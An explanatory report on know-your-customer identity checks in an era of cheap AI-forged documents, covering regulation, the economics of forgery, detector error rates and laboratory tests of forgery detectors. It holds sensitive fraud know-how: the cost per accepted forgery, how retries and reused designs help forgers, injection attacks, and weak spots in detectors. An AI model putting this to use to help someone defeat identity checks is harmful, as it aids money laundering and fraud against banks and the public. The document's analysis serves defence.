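# Know-Your-Customer Checks When Documents Are Cheap to Forge

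## What a know-your-customer check is meant to establish

A know-your-customer (KYC) check is the set of steps a business takes, before and while serving a customer, to establish who the customer is and, if it is a company, who owns or controls it. Banks run these checks because the law requires it. People who launder money, evade sanctions or borrow with no intention of repaying want accounts that cannot be traced to them. Company registers, online marketplaces, AI services and compute providers (companies that rent out the computing power used to train and run AI models) have adopted some of the same steps.

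Most KYC checks rely on documents. An identity document is a passport, driving licence or identity card issued by a state. A supporting document is any other paper offered as proof, such as a bank statement, payslip, utility bill, invoice or company certificate. Good forgeries of either kind used to take skill. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of 53 publications on forged identity documents, describes generative AI tools that let people with little technical knowledge produce convincing forgeries. How much this weakens a check depends on what the documents were used to establish.

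### Opening an account from a phone

Take a fictional company that imports bicycle parts. Its director, sitting at home, downloads a bank's app and applies for a business account.

The bank begins by collecting details that it has not yet verified. It asks for the director's full name, date of birth, home address and identification number. It also asks for the company's legal name and form, registered address and registration number, and the names of the people who may act for it.

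The document check comes next. The director photographs both sides of her driving licence. Software examines the layout and typeface, compares the printed details with those in the barcode, and looks for security features such as holograms or fine background patterns. It then accepts the licence, rejects it or sends it to a human reviewer. For the company, she uploads a certificate of incorporation and perhaps a utility bill for the office address. The bank could also run an issuer check, which uses a database query or digital signature to confirm a claim with the body that issued the document, instead of judging how the document looks.

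Then the director takes a selfie or a short video. Software compares her face with the photograph on the licence, while a liveness check tests whether a live person is in front of the camera rather than a print, mask or screen.

The ownership check is harder. The bank has to find each beneficial owner, meaning any human being who ultimately owns or controls the company. The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation sets the ownership threshold at 25% and has banks multiply the stakes along each chain and add up the results. Suppose the director holds 40% of the shares, an investor holds 10%, and a holding company has the remaining 50%. The same investor owns 40% of the holding company, and small shareholders own the rest of it. The investor's indirect stake is 40% of 50%, or 20%, and his direct 10% brings the total to 30%. He counts as a beneficial owner, although he has no majority in either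 company and has never used the bank's app. Someone with no shares also counts if he can impose decisions on the company by other means, and the bank must look for such control even when the shareholdings seem clear.

Once the bank has the names, it screens them against sanctions lists and checks whether anyone is a politically exposed person, meaning a senior public official or that official's relative or close associate. A screening tool compares names, so a false name will usually produce no match.

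Monitoring begins once the account opens. A bicycle-parts importer ought to pay suppliers and receive money from shops. If dozens of strangers start sending it small sums and it moves the money abroad the same afternoon, the bank has grounds to question the director. Monitoring relies on what the customer does, while the earlier steps relied mostly on what she provided.

### Four questions, one of them about forgery

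In the course of all this, the bank uses documents to settle four things:

1. Was this document really issued by the authority named on it?
2. Are its contents true?
3. Does it belong to the person presenting it?
4. Is that person the one who really controls the account or the company?

With a perfect forgery detector, one that never passed a fake or refused a genuine document, the bank would know for certain whether the named authority issued the document, but it would still have to answer the other three questions.

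One question for a know-your-customer check is whether a document's contents are true. A genuine certificate of incorporation proves that a register recorded a company, but not that the address or the directors are real, which depends on what the register checked when they were entered. People can also obtain genuine identity documents with false details. Das and colleagues regard a compromise at the point of issue as rare, though potentially systemic when it happens. Such a compromise matters most for synthetic identities, which belong to no real person and usually mix real and invented details. If a fraudster persuades an authority to issue a card in a synthetic identity's name, the card is not a forgery, so checking for forgery won't expose the fraud.

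Whether the document belongs to the person presenting it is a separate question, and the software industry treats it as one. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body, certifies automated document checks under its *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements*, which cover only authenticity. Separate requirements cover the liveness check and the comparison of the selfie with the document's photograph. Under the authenticity rules, a scan of a genuine licence does not count as inauthentic, and the replay of images stolen by malware is out of scope. This division is sensible for a test laboratory, but a product could earn a flawless result and still accept a thief who submits somebody else's licence.

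Documents give the least help in establishing control. A front person is a real person who lends their name or genuine documents to someone else. Suppose the director of the bicycle company is a student whom a stranger has paid to apply. Her licence is genuine, its contents are true, and the live face in the selfie is hers. Nothing in the file identifies the stranger who will use the account. If the business is also a shell company, which has no real operations and can be used to hide its beneficial owner, its corporate papers will be in order too. Any evidence against the arrangement has to come from outside the file, from the pattern of payments, the device that logs in, or a conversation in which the student cannot explain what the company sells.

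Forgery detection still matters because a bank that accepts a forged document has very little chance of getting the later steps right. When a fraudster puts his own photograph on a forged licence, the selfie match succeeds without establishing who he is, since the software is comparing his face with his own picture. The bank then screens a name he made up.

Many documents also cannot be authenticated from an image, however good the detector. The FIDO Alliance sorts documents into five tiers. At the top are those with a chip whose cryptographic features show which organisation issued them. In the middle are cards with features such as microprinting and colour-shifting ink, though the Alliance warns that a phone camera may not capture all of these under ordinary light. At the bottom are documents with no physical security features. The Alliance rates confidence in their authenticity from a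 digital image as "nil", leaving only basic checks of their data against an authoritative source. The tiers cover documents used for identification, but the same reasoning applies to payslips and utility bills, which also lack such features.

### Errors and attacks

Two error rates describe how well a check performs. The false accept rate is the share of forged or fraudulent submissions that it passes, and the false reject rate is the share of genuine submissions that it refuses. If 100 of 10,000 applications contain a forged document, a check with a false accept rate of 5% and a false reject rate of 2% passes 5 forgeries and stops 95. It also refuses 198 honest applicants, who make up about two thirds of everyone it refuses. Overall accuracy would hide these errors, because a check that passed everybody would be right 99% of the time. Designers can usually lower one rate by letting the other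 rise, so both are needed to judge a check.

The FIDO Alliance defines its document false accept rate over transactions that involve fabricated or altered documents. A front person who presents her own genuine licence is not counted, so a bank can't use a vendor's low rate to judge its exposure to front persons.

Attacks on a remote check differ in where the false material enters. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera a forged or copied document, or a fake face. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds a false image or video into the check without using the camera. Software can look for physical traces of a presentation attack, such as the rippled interference patterns that often appear in a photo of a screen, or the lack of depth in a flat print. An injected image may never have been in front of a lens, so it may lack these traces. The FIDO Alliance therefore treats injection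 as a problem of securing the path between the capture device and the rest of the system.

In their survey, Das and colleagues identify weak points beyond the image itself, including the score the software produces, the log it keeps and the reply it sends to the bank's systems. An attacker who can alter the reply does not need a good forgery. Reading the chip in a passport or card guards against visual forgery, but they note that it requires a compatible reader, does not suit many remote checks, and is still vulnerable to attacks that relay a genuine chip's signal from elsewhere.

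### What the law requires of banks

The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body whose Recommendations countries are supposed to write into their own law. The FATF (2012) text has changed many times, most recently in June 2026. Recommendation 10 covers customer due diligence, the legal name for most of what the bicycle company went through. It calls for verification from reliable, independent sources, which can be documents, data or other information, so documents have never been the only option. Recommendation 24 covers companies and makes governments responsible for ensuring that accurate information on beneficial owners exists and that the authorities can get it.

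The standard has become more relaxed about customers the bank never meets. In February 2025, FATF (2025) amended it to list remote business as an example of potentially higher risk only where the bank lacks appropriate safeguards, explaining that remote dealing had become normal in many countries and that digital identity systems may reduce the risk. The amendments also aimed to bring in some of the 1.4 billion people without a bank account, many of whom stricter paperwork would shut out.

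National and EU rules are more specific about which documents count. The US rule is *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, published in the eCFR, the federal government's online edition of its regulations. The table compares it with the EU regulation.

| Whom the bank verifies | Documents the rule names | Other means the rule allows |
|---|---|---|
| US: a person | Unexpired government-issued identification showing nationality or residence, with a photograph or similar safeguard | Contacting the customer; comparing details with a credit agency, public database or other source; references from other financial institutions; a financial statement |
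| US: a company | Certified articles of incorporation, a government-issued business licence, a partnership agreement or a trust instrument | The same as for a person |
| EU: the customer, or anyone acting for the customer | An identity document, passport or equivalent, plus information from reliable and independent sources where relevant | Electronic identification that meets the EU's "substantial" or "high" assurance level |
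| EU: a beneficial owner | The same as for the customer | The same as for the customer, or reasonable measures to obtain information from the customer or other reliable sources; in addition, the bank must always consult the central ownership registers |

The US rule requires a bank to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's true identity. This is a test of the bank's procedures and state of mind, so a bank can comply and still be wrong about who the customer is. Some of the evidence the rule lists is weaker than it looks. A partnership agreement is a private contract that the partners write themselves, so no outside authority issues it. A financial statement is listed as a non-documentary method, but it is a document that a customer could forge. The bank may verify the customer's identity within a reasonable time after the account opens, and its records need only describe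 the document it relied on.

Under the US rule, a bank checks the people with authority or control over a company's account only when it cannot verify the company by the ordinary methods. A separate provision covers beneficial owners, and a companion rule on bank programmes in the eCFR requires banks to maintain and update information about them according to risk. This part of US law is changing. In *The End of the Onboarding Snapshot*, an article for a vendor of monitoring software, Díaz Santos (2026) discusses a due diligence proposal from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, and expects such checks to become continuous.

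The EU regulation, which EUR-Lex dates to May 2024, applies from 10 July 2027, or from 2029 for two categories of business. It requires banks to examine control more directly. They must identify the beneficial owners, find out whether the customer is acting for somebody else, and verify that a person who claims to represent a company has the authority to do so. They must also collect the names of nominees, people who hold shares or directorships on another's behalf. If a bank cannot complete these steps, it may not open the account. However, if it has exhausted every means and found no beneficial owner, it records that fact and verifies the company's senior managers instead.

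How far EU banks will continue to rely on photographed documents depends on technical standards drafted by AMLA, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority. An earlier version, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 7 Verification measures conducted on a non-face-to-face basis*, required electronic identification for remote customers and allowed remotely captured documents only where electronic identification was unavailable or banks could not reasonably expect it. AMLA published its final report on 30 September 2026. AMLA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026) address which sources banks may use to verify identity and what features an electronic identity must have. They cover documents, electronic credentials and alternative digital methods, according to Liang's *European Union sets new identity verification standards under AMLR* (2026).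 The European Commission still has to adopt the standards.

Electronic identification would remove much of the opportunity for forgery, since the bank would no longer be judging a picture of a card. It would do little to stop a student from signing in with her own credentials on a stranger's behalf.

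## What cheaper forgery changes in theory

A bank learns something from a passport because a dishonest applicant would have trouble getting a convincing one. The economic theory behind this began with hiring. An employer cannot see in advance how productive an applicant will be, so Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked when signals, the things an applicant can choose to acquire and show, are informative. He concluded that a signal such as a degree separates applicants only if less capable people need more money or effort to acquire it. If everyone needed the same amount, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Spence thought the analysis could also cover loans and consumer credit.

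In his numerical example, an employer pays 2 to workers with a required amount of education, y, and 1 to everyone else. Meeting the requirement costs y for less capable workers and y/2 for capable ones, so only capable workers find it worthwhile when y is between 1 and 2. If schooling becomes easier for less capable workers and their cost falls to 0.6y, the requirement must exceed about 1.67 to keep them out, while capable workers still won't meet a requirement above 2. Once the cost is y/2 for both groups, no requirement separates them.

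An identity document is an unusual signal because an honest applicant normally has one already and can show it at almost no cost. It therefore screens people only if a false one costs dishonest applicants more than they gain from it. When they can produce any document for a few dollars, asking for more documents may even make matters worse, because finding an old utility bill can be harder for an honest applicant than making one is for a forger.

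The economics of crime supplies the other half of the comparison. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Fearon (2013), in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, applied similar reasoning to people who pass themselves off as someone else, with a minor's fake driving licence as one of his examples. Let p be the chance that a false document passes inspection, v the value of passing, c the penalty for being caught and e the cost of trying. If the checker inspects everyone, trying pays when

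pv − (1 − p)c > e.

A forger who applies from another country under an invented name may face almost no penalty. Setting c to zero and dividing by p gives e/p < v, so the forger goes ahead when the cost of an attempt, divided by its chance of success, is less than the gain.

### The cost of one accepted forgery

The chance p is the false accept rate from the previous section. If a check passes one forgery in ten, a forger pays for ten documents on average for each one accepted. The average cost per accepted document is therefore the price of a document divided by p.

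The table applies this to two prices. 404 Media's *Inside the Underground Site Where ‘Neural Networks’ Churn Out Fake IDs* gave $15 as one service's price, and Biometric Update's *Au10tix researchers discover relaunched fake ID generation site OnlyFake* reported a later bulk offer of 1,000 documents for $1,500. The false accept rates are those of three commercial products in a US government test, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* and *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. The last two columns give the chance of at least one success in n independent tries, 1 − (1 − p)^n.

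| False accept rate | Cost per accepted document at $15 | Cost at $1.50 | Chance of success in 3 tries | Chance in 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.79% | $109 | $11 | 36% | 95% |
| 5.7% | $263 | $26 | 16% | 69% |
| 0.88% | $1,705 | $170 | 3% | 16% |

A tenfold fall in the price of forgeries cancels a tenfold reduction in a check's false accept rate. A check with a 0.88% false accept rate costs a forger who buys in bulk only about 50% more than a check with a 13.79% rate costs one who buys singly. Whether these costs deter forgers depends on what they stand to gain. Someone after a $100 sign-up bonus would give up at $109, but a launderer who expects to move $10,000 through the account would pay $1,705.

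Conversely, a low price can make forgery look cheaper than it is. Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, model workers who buy AI output and submit it as their own. They point out that if each unit of bought output adds only a fraction of a unit to the signal, the buyer's real price is the sticker price divided by that fraction, so poor fakes cost more than their sticker price. A forger whose $1.50 documents fail a thousand times for every success spends about as much per success as one whose $150 documents fail ten times.

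### Why attempts are not independent

The retry formula treats attempts as independent, each with the same chance of passing. But a false accept rate is an average over many forgeries. A rate of 13.79% could mean that every forgery has a 13.79% chance of passing, or that 13.79% of forgery designs always pass and the rest always fail. In the second case, submitting the same design 20 times leaves the chance of success at about 14% instead of raising it to 95%. But once a forger has found a design that passes, each further account costs $15 instead of $109. The formula then overstates what one persistent amateur can achieve and understates what an organised group can do after its first success.

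Failed attempts can also spoil later ones. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports that researchers trying to get fake US Facebook accounts past text-message verification succeeded 21% of the time with one large supplier of this service and over 90% with another. A failed registration could lead a platform to ban the internet address behind it. These were phone checks, but a bank that records which device or address sent a forgery can also block later attempts from it.

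This is why retry limits matter. Suppose each document costs the forger $15, a fresh identity with its own phone number, device and personal data costs another $50, and the false accept rate is 13.79%. The expected cost per accepted document is the expected cost of the documents plus the cost of a fresh identity divided by the chance that it succeeds within the limit. That comes to about $161 if the bank allows 20 tries per identity, $248 with three tries, and $471 with one. The limit has to attach to something that is costly to replace. A limit per name does little, because a forger can invent another name for nothing. Phone numbers have proved weak too. Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy (2014), in *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts and found that criminals made heavy use of free internet phone services.

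A bank would be unwise to allow only one try, since honest people sometimes take blurred photographs. Suppose a check refuses 3.15% of genuine documents and accepts 0.88% of forgeries, and its errors are independent. Allowing a second try cuts the chance of refusing an honest customer to about 0.1%, while raising a forger's chance of success to only about 1.8%.

### How many honest people the check refuses

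Suppose 100,000 people apply for accounts and 1% of them, an illustrative figure, submit forged documents. The two checks below are real products from the same US government test.

| | 13.79% false accepts, 0.6% false rejects | 0.88% false accepts, 3.15% false rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Forgeries passed, of 1,000 | 138 | 9 |
| Honest applicants refused, of 99,000 | 594 | 3,119 |
| Share of refusals that are forgeries | 59% | 24% |

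Only about a quarter of the people the stricter check turns away are forgers, so the bank can't treat a refusal as proof of fraud, and somebody has to review more than 4,000 cases. The stricter check stops 129 more forgeries but turns away about 2,500 more honest people, or roughly 20 for each additional forgery stopped. It is therefore worth having only if accepting a forgery costs the bank more than about 20 times as much as refusing an honest customer.

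If cheaper forgery raises the forged share to 10%, the stricter check refuses fewer than two additional honest people for each additional forgery it stops, and 78% of its refusals are forgeries. This makes it much easier to justify, although it passes 88 forgeries instead of 9. The weaker check passes 1,379.

A bank could also put less weight on the document. In *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, Qian and Yu (2026) study an employer who can observe credentials and work history directly but must infer everything else from materials that applicants can embellish. They judge hiring rules by the value of the resulting hires minus what applicants spend on embellishment. As the ability to embellish varies more among applicants with the same credentials, the best possible rule converges on hiring by the observable facts alone. A two-track rule captures nearly all of the value that remains in the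 other materials. Under this rule, the employer accepts applicants with strong records directly and lets some of the others qualify through a demanding report.

The equivalent for a bank would be to rely on issuer checks where an issuer can confirm the applicant's details, and to keep documents as a second route for people with thin records. The theorem does not transfer directly, because Qian and Yu assume that skill at embellishing is unrelated to an applicant's hidden quality, whereas a forged passport, if detected, reveals a good deal about the applicant. The employer in their model also has a fixed number of places, whereas a bank can accept every honest applicant.

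### Was the document ever the barrier?

There is a good case that the price of a false document was never much of an obstacle, although this section has so far treated it as one that AI has lowered. Entrust, which sells identity checks, notes in *Identity in the Age of Deepfakes* (2025) that templates had been available online for years and that fraudsters could use Photoshop to turn them into images of documents. Lee and Holt (2020), in *Counterfeit Identity Documents on the Open and Dark Web*, catalogued 1,648 products from 19 sellers in 2018 and 2019 and found an editable passport file for $2. The average asking price for a fake was $742, but nearly all sellers shipped by post or courier, so most of these prices were for physical documents, which a remote check does not require. In *Illuminating the dark web market of fraudulent identity documents and personal information*, Devlin, Chadwick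 and colleagues found that digital items such as scans and templates already dominated the identity listings on two dark-web markets in 2020 and 2021.

Even the $15 service may have used little AI, since Resistant AI's *The truth about OnlyFake and generative AI fraud*, also a vendor's article, found very little evidence that AI created its documents. But general image models can now produce fake identity documents, and did so in 92% of 75 attempts in an audit described in Biometric Update's *16 major AI image models found vulnerable to synthetic ID generation*.

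If fakes were already cheap, something else must have limited fraud. For stolen US bank passwords, Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* that the limit was the need for money mules. US banks must refund customers for unauthorised transfers, so they can hardly allow password-only transfers that they cannot reverse. The thief therefore needs a mule, a person with a genuine account who receives the stolen money and forwards it by an irreversible route. In their example, a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 and wires $8,100 onwards. When the bank reverses the first transfer, the victim gets the $9,000 back, the thief keeps the $8,100, and the mule owes that amount.

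They argue that mules, not passwords, were scarce. One industry report they cite put the ratio of stolen credentials to available mules as high as 10,000 to 1. Sellers charged $500 for credentials to accounts said to hold $10 million, which makes little sense if the accounts were easy to empty. By the same logic, cheap forged documents would add to the inputs criminals already had in excess, while front persons, usable stolen data and ways to cash out would remain scarce.

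But the same paper contains the best reason to doubt this conclusion, which is that a thief who can open an account in a false name does not need a mule. Florêncio and Herley thought this route unattractive because US banks required a visit to a branch, usually with a camera, and because forging documents added "effort, expense and risk". Remote account opening removes the visit, and cheap forgery removes much of the expense. They also cite an estimate that a mule was worth slightly less than $10,000 to a gang, so even $1,705 for an accepted document looks affordable. Banks would still freeze an account soon after fraudulent transfers reached it, so a gang would need a steady supply of accounts, and cheap documents help most with supply. The effect of cheaper forgery therefore depends on how well an account in a false name can replace a mule's.

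Current asking prices are consistent with both views. A 2026 price index from the security firm SOCRadar lists a US Social Security number at $1 to $6, a scan of an identity document at $30 to $60, and a cryptocurrency exchange account at about $100 to more than $1,000. Working accounts are evidently scarcer than documents, but part of the price difference may be the cost of getting a document past the check. Florêncio and Herley also warned that advertised prices show only what sellers asked, since nobody had published an observation of an actual sale.

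Prices over time would be more informative about what limits fraud. The Cambridge index shows that the cost of a fake account can reflect the strength of a check. Text-message verification averaged $4.93 in Japan and $0.10 in the UK, and the researchers attribute the gap to SIM card costs and photo-identification rules. If documents were the barrier to fraudulent bank accounts, the price of a verified account should fall when documents become cheaper. If the barrier were finding front persons or cashing out, the price should hardly move. Losses would also help distinguish these cases. If cashing out were the constraint, forged applications could multiply while losses stayed flat, with many of the new accounts sitting idle or frozen. If documents were the constraint, losses should rise, and gangs should recruit fewer front persons as forgeries replace them.

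Fearon's model shows why the number of forgeries alone could be misleading. Suppose a bank sends only some applications to a human reviewer, each review costs $5, a missed forgery costs $500, and reviewers catch 90% of the forgeries they see. Reviewing saves the bank money when forgeries make up more than 5 ÷ (500 × 0.9), or about 1.1%, of applications. Above that share, the bank reviews more applications and forging becomes less attractive. Below it, the bank reviews fewer and forging increases. The share therefore settles at 1.1% whatever a forged document costs, unless forging becomes so attractive that the bank reviews every application. Cheaper forgery would then raise the bank's review costs without increasing the amount of forgery. Better forgeries would raise the share, to 2% if reviewers caught only half of those they saw.

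The most direct test would measure whether passing the check still predicts honesty. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, ran this kind of test on job applications on the platform Freelancer.com. Before AI writing tools, an application one standard deviation more tailored than average improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26, and tailoring predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After the tools spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted completion. In the paper's model of a market without the signal, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

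Banks do not see what refused applicants would have done, but they could compare customers they accepted on documents alone with similar customers whose details the document's issuer confirmed. If cheap forgery is letting in people whom the price of a fake once kept out, fraud should have risen faster among customers accepted on documents alone.

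## Laboratory tests of forged documents and of software that detects them

The cost of an accepted forgery depends on the false accept rate, which the previous section took from a test of commercial products. Academic researchers instead measure this rate by making their own forgeries, mostly with AI tools that anyone can use, and running publicly available detectors on them. Outsiders can examine these experiments more closely than they can a vendor's product, but the documents are often mock-ups, and the detectors may be quite unlike the ones banks buy.

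### What image generators get wrong

The maker of a genuine identity card may engrave the portrait with a laser, print the background and the holder's details by different processes, and add microtext, which is lettering too small to read without magnification. Each process leaves its own texture. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) examined AI-generated images for these textures, as a document examiner would. The study is qualitative; he picked examples to illustrate how the models behave and reported no error rates.

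He first had models draw whole documents from a written description. The models produced pseudo-letters, unworn surfaces and some cartoon-like pictures. Several put a bear on a Californian driving licence because the prompt mentioned California.

He then asked ten models to place a clean template in an everyday scene, as though someone had photographed the card on a table. The models kept the layout but distorted letters, got the card's proportions wrong and redrew the security patterns as smooth gradients.

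When Vinogradov had models swap the portrait, they smoothed away background patterns and made microtext unreadable elsewhere on the card, even when he marked out the area to change. Their imitations of laser engraving looked like grey digital photographs with artificial grain. When he had them add a few lines of text, the new lettering often differed from the surrounding text in font, size and spacing.

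Vinogradov concludes that these models, used without modification, pose a limited threat to checks that analyse texture and materials. Such analysis is harder in remote checks because the applicant takes the photograph, and blur, poor light and compression can remove the fine detail that separates an engraved portrait from an imitation. He therefore considers low-quality images a major weakness. The remedies he discusses include a minimum resolution and a short video of the customer tilting the card, which shows how the hologram changes.

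Forgers can easily buy templates, so they also don't need to create a card from scratch. Vinogradov, like Resistant AI, suspects that underground sellers use AI only for parts of the job, such as producing the portrait. If so, the models' failure to invent a convincing layout does not stop these sellers, and the quality of smaller edits matters more.

Lettering in those edits has improved quickly, at least in English. In 200 attempts to rewrite text fields on identity documents, Das and colleagues found that the models produced correct characters in 98% of the English fields, 12% of the Chinese and 6% of the Bengali. On a card with two scripts, the non-Latin text is therefore a good place to look for signs of forgery, though this may not last. For *AIForge-Doc*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried several image models for forging receipts and forms, and rejected OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 because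 its lettering was blurred and too bold. Scam AI, a detection company where one of those researchers works, now lists a second version of the collection with 3,066 forgeries, all by GPT-Image-2.

### Nine detectors and 140 fake cards

Das and colleagues also ran their own detection test. They built 140 synthetic identity cards from public reference images of European and Indian documents, using generative editing to replace the faces and text. They printed the cards on plastic and photographed each with four devices, which gave 560 attack images. For comparison, they took 136 photographs of genuine documents under matching conditions.

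Nine publicly available models then classified the images, which were all new to them. Four were general-purpose AI models from OpenAI and Google, which returned a verdict and a confidence score in response to a fixed prompt. The other five were image-analysis networks trained or adapted to detect forgeries, mostly on mock identity cards. Each model produces a score, and the tester chooses the cut-off above which a document passes. The table gives the error rates at the default cut-off and at two stricter ones.

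| Model | Forgeries passed, default | Genuine documents refused, default | Genuine refused when 10% of forgeries pass | Genuine refused when 1% of forgeries pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37% | 6% | 26% | 78% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 37% | 0% | 51% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 18% | 42% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 3% | 97% | 100% |
| DINOv2 | 27% | 38% | 74% | 97% |
| AS-DPAD | 28% | 32% | 49% | 79% |
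| EdgeDoc | 31% | 76% | 97% | 98% |
| Sunlight | 25% | 62% | 91% | 94% |
| Two-Branch | 32% | 82% | 91% | 100% |

At its default cut-off, GPT-5 accepted 37% of the forgeries. By the previous section's arithmetic, a forger who pays $15 per document would spend about $40 for each one accepted, plus the cost of printing. Tightening the cut-off until only 1% of forgeries pass would raise that to $1,500, but the check would refuse 78% of honest customers. No bank could rely on such a check alone. The strictest commercial product in the government test had far lower error rates of both kinds, although it was tested on different forgeries.

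The figures for the 1% cut-off are rough because 1% of 560 images is only five or six photographs. Each card appears four times, so two unusually good cards could determine the result. The 10% cut-off is more dependable because it rests on 56 images, but even there the best model refused about a quarter of the genuine documents. GPT-5 Mini scored 0% because it accepted most documents, including more than a third of the forgeries.

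The three detectors at the bottom of the table refused most genuine documents even at the default cut-off. EdgeDoc was trained on FantasyID, a public collection of invented identity cards, and Sunlight came from a contest that used the same collection. A likely reason for the refusals is that real documents look different from the mock cards that stood for genuine ones in training. Both detectors also target digital edits, whereas the attackers' cards in this test were physical objects, but that would not explain why the detectors refused real documents.

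### Mock cards and real documents

Das and colleagues call this mismatch between public test conditions and everyday use the "reality gap". It exists largely because privacy law prevents researchers from publishing other people's passports, so they make substitutes. Of the nine public datasets or dataset families that the survey compares, only one contains material from genuine documents, and it consists of anonymised patches from 30 people's Spanish cards. In the rest, the "genuine" examples are laminated paper, plastic cards with invented holders or digital templates. None of these has the holograms and special inks of a government card.

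The datasets also cover a limited range of attacks. Six of the nine contain only physical copies, such as printouts and photographs of screens. One detector made no errors on a set of unfamiliar mock cards, but that set contained no digitally altered documents, so the result is little indication of how the detector would handle an AI-edited licence uploaded as a file.

FantasyID is closer to current attacks. Its makers printed 362 invented cards in 13 designs, photographed and scanned them, and altered the images with face-swapping and AI text-editing software. In 2025 the DeepID challenge tested entries from 26 teams on these cards and on a private set of 20,000 real identity documents. Das and colleagues report error rates on such edits for two existing detectors of altered photographs, TruFor and MMFusion. The average of the false accept and false reject rates was 24% to 31% on altered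 text and 37% to 58% on swapped faces. Guessing would give 50%. Face-swapping software blends the edges of the new face into the old picture, which removes the seam that such detectors rely on.

Kumar, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *Field-Localized Forgery Detection for Digital Identity Documents*, found that scoring a card's photograph and text fields separately detected forgeries better than analysing the whole card. Their field-by-field detector finds and scores each field, then judges the card by the most suspicious one. They compared the two methods by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen forgery as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine document, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On FantasyID, the whole-card detector scored between 0.47 and 0.53. The field-by-field detector reached 0.83 for altered faces, 0.93 for altered text and 0.84 for cards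 with both.

Part of that difference may come from training, because the whole-card network was trained from scratch on a small collection, while the other started from a network that already recognised images. The better detector was still far from usable alone. With the cut-off set to pass 10% of forgeries, it refused 27% of genuine cards in the text test and 43% in the face test. Kumar and colleagues trained and tested it on cards from the same collection, so its results on real documents could be worse.

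Besides making public research look too good, the reality gap can lead it to understate how well commercial detectors work. In two competitions that Das and colleagues discuss, models trained on large private collections from industry clearly outperformed those trained on public data. A weak result from a public detector is therefore poor evidence that a bank's own product fails as badly.

Commercial access to real documents does not guarantee that a detector will catch forgeries either. Das and colleagues describe one study of 20,448 real Canadian identity cards in which researchers grouped images that resembled one another. The groups exposed 276 fraudulent cards, 222 of which existing detectors had missed. The study does not give a false accept rate for those detectors, because it counts only the fraudulent cards that grouping could find. It does show the value of comparing applications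 with each other. A forger who reuses a successful design saves money, as the previous section explained, but also produces cards that look alike.

### Why a payslip is harder to judge than a passport

A state issues passports in a small number of designs and tries to make them hard to copy. Genuine passports of the same series look nearly alike, reference images are public, and the printed details must agree with the machine-readable lines. Software can compare a submitted image with a known pattern and check for specific expected features.

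The software has much less to check on a payslip. Employers can lay out their payslips as they like, so an unfamiliar design is not a sign of forgery, and there is no hologram or microtext. Many payslips, invoices and bank statements also begin as digital files. Payroll software draws a number on a blank page, and an editing program can draw a different number just as cleanly. These files never had the printing texture that gave away Vinogradov's portraits. A detector can still look for traces of editing in the image or for inconsistent contents.

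Wu and colleagues tested how well detectors find traces of AI editing. They took 4,061 receipts and forms from four public collections in nine languages, and had one of two AI image editors change a single number in each. An edit took less than a second and cost about one cent. They checked every result and kept only those with legible, realistic lettering, so the collection shows the editors' best work. The median altered area was 0.92% of the image.

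Three detectors were tested on 812 of these forgeries and the 812 genuine originals. TruFor, which looks for inconsistencies in camera noise, had an AUC of 0.751, compared with 0.96 on a standard set of altered photographs. DocTamper, which was trained on documents with conventional text edits, had an AUC of 0.563, down from 0.98 on its own test set. GPT-4o, an older general-purpose OpenAI model, had an AUC of 0.509, which is no better than guessing.

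Wu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the way image models work. A conventional edit pastes in characters from elsewhere, which can leave a seam or a duplicated patch. An image model generates new pixels to match their surroundings, including the noise. This explanation is plausible, but both the kind of image and the kind of edit were new to TruFor. Wu and colleagues did not test it on conventionally edited documents, so the experiment does not separate the two effects.

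The choice of which fields to edit may also have made the test harder than a typical income check. In the largest of the four collections, 931 of the 1,696 edits changed a telephone number and another 457 changed a number in an address. A false total may disagree with the items above it, but a wrong telephone number conflicts with nothing else on a receipt.

### Detectors with the wrong cut-off

A detector can distinguish the forged part of a document from the rest and still fail to flag it. *DocForge-Bench* (Zhao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 detectors, without retraining, on eight datasets of altered receipts, identity cards and other images with text. The detectors score each pixel for how likely it is to be forged. Several ranked the altered pixels above the others reasonably well, with a pixel-level AUC of 0.76 or more, but at the standard cut-off of 0.5 they located almost none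 of the alterations correctly.

This happens because researchers developed most of these cut-offs on photographs, where a forger typically alters 10% to 30% of the picture. In the eight datasets, the altered share was 0.27% to 4.17%. Suppose a detector finds every altered pixel in an image of one million pixels and wrongly marks 1% of the rest. If 20% of the image is forged, about 96% of the marked pixels are forged. If only 0.27% is forged, that share falls to 21%, which makes the forged digits hard to pick out. Detectors also score documents differently from photographs, so a cut-off chosen for photographs may mark nothing in a document.

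Zhao and colleagues found that, in the stronger cases they tried, choosing a new cut-off from ten example documents closed 39% to 55% of the gap between the standard result and the best that any cut-off could achieve. A lender with a few confirmed forgeries of its own could therefore improve an off-the-shelf detector cheaply. Part of the remaining gap cannot be closed, because the best possible result assumes an ideal cut-off for each image.

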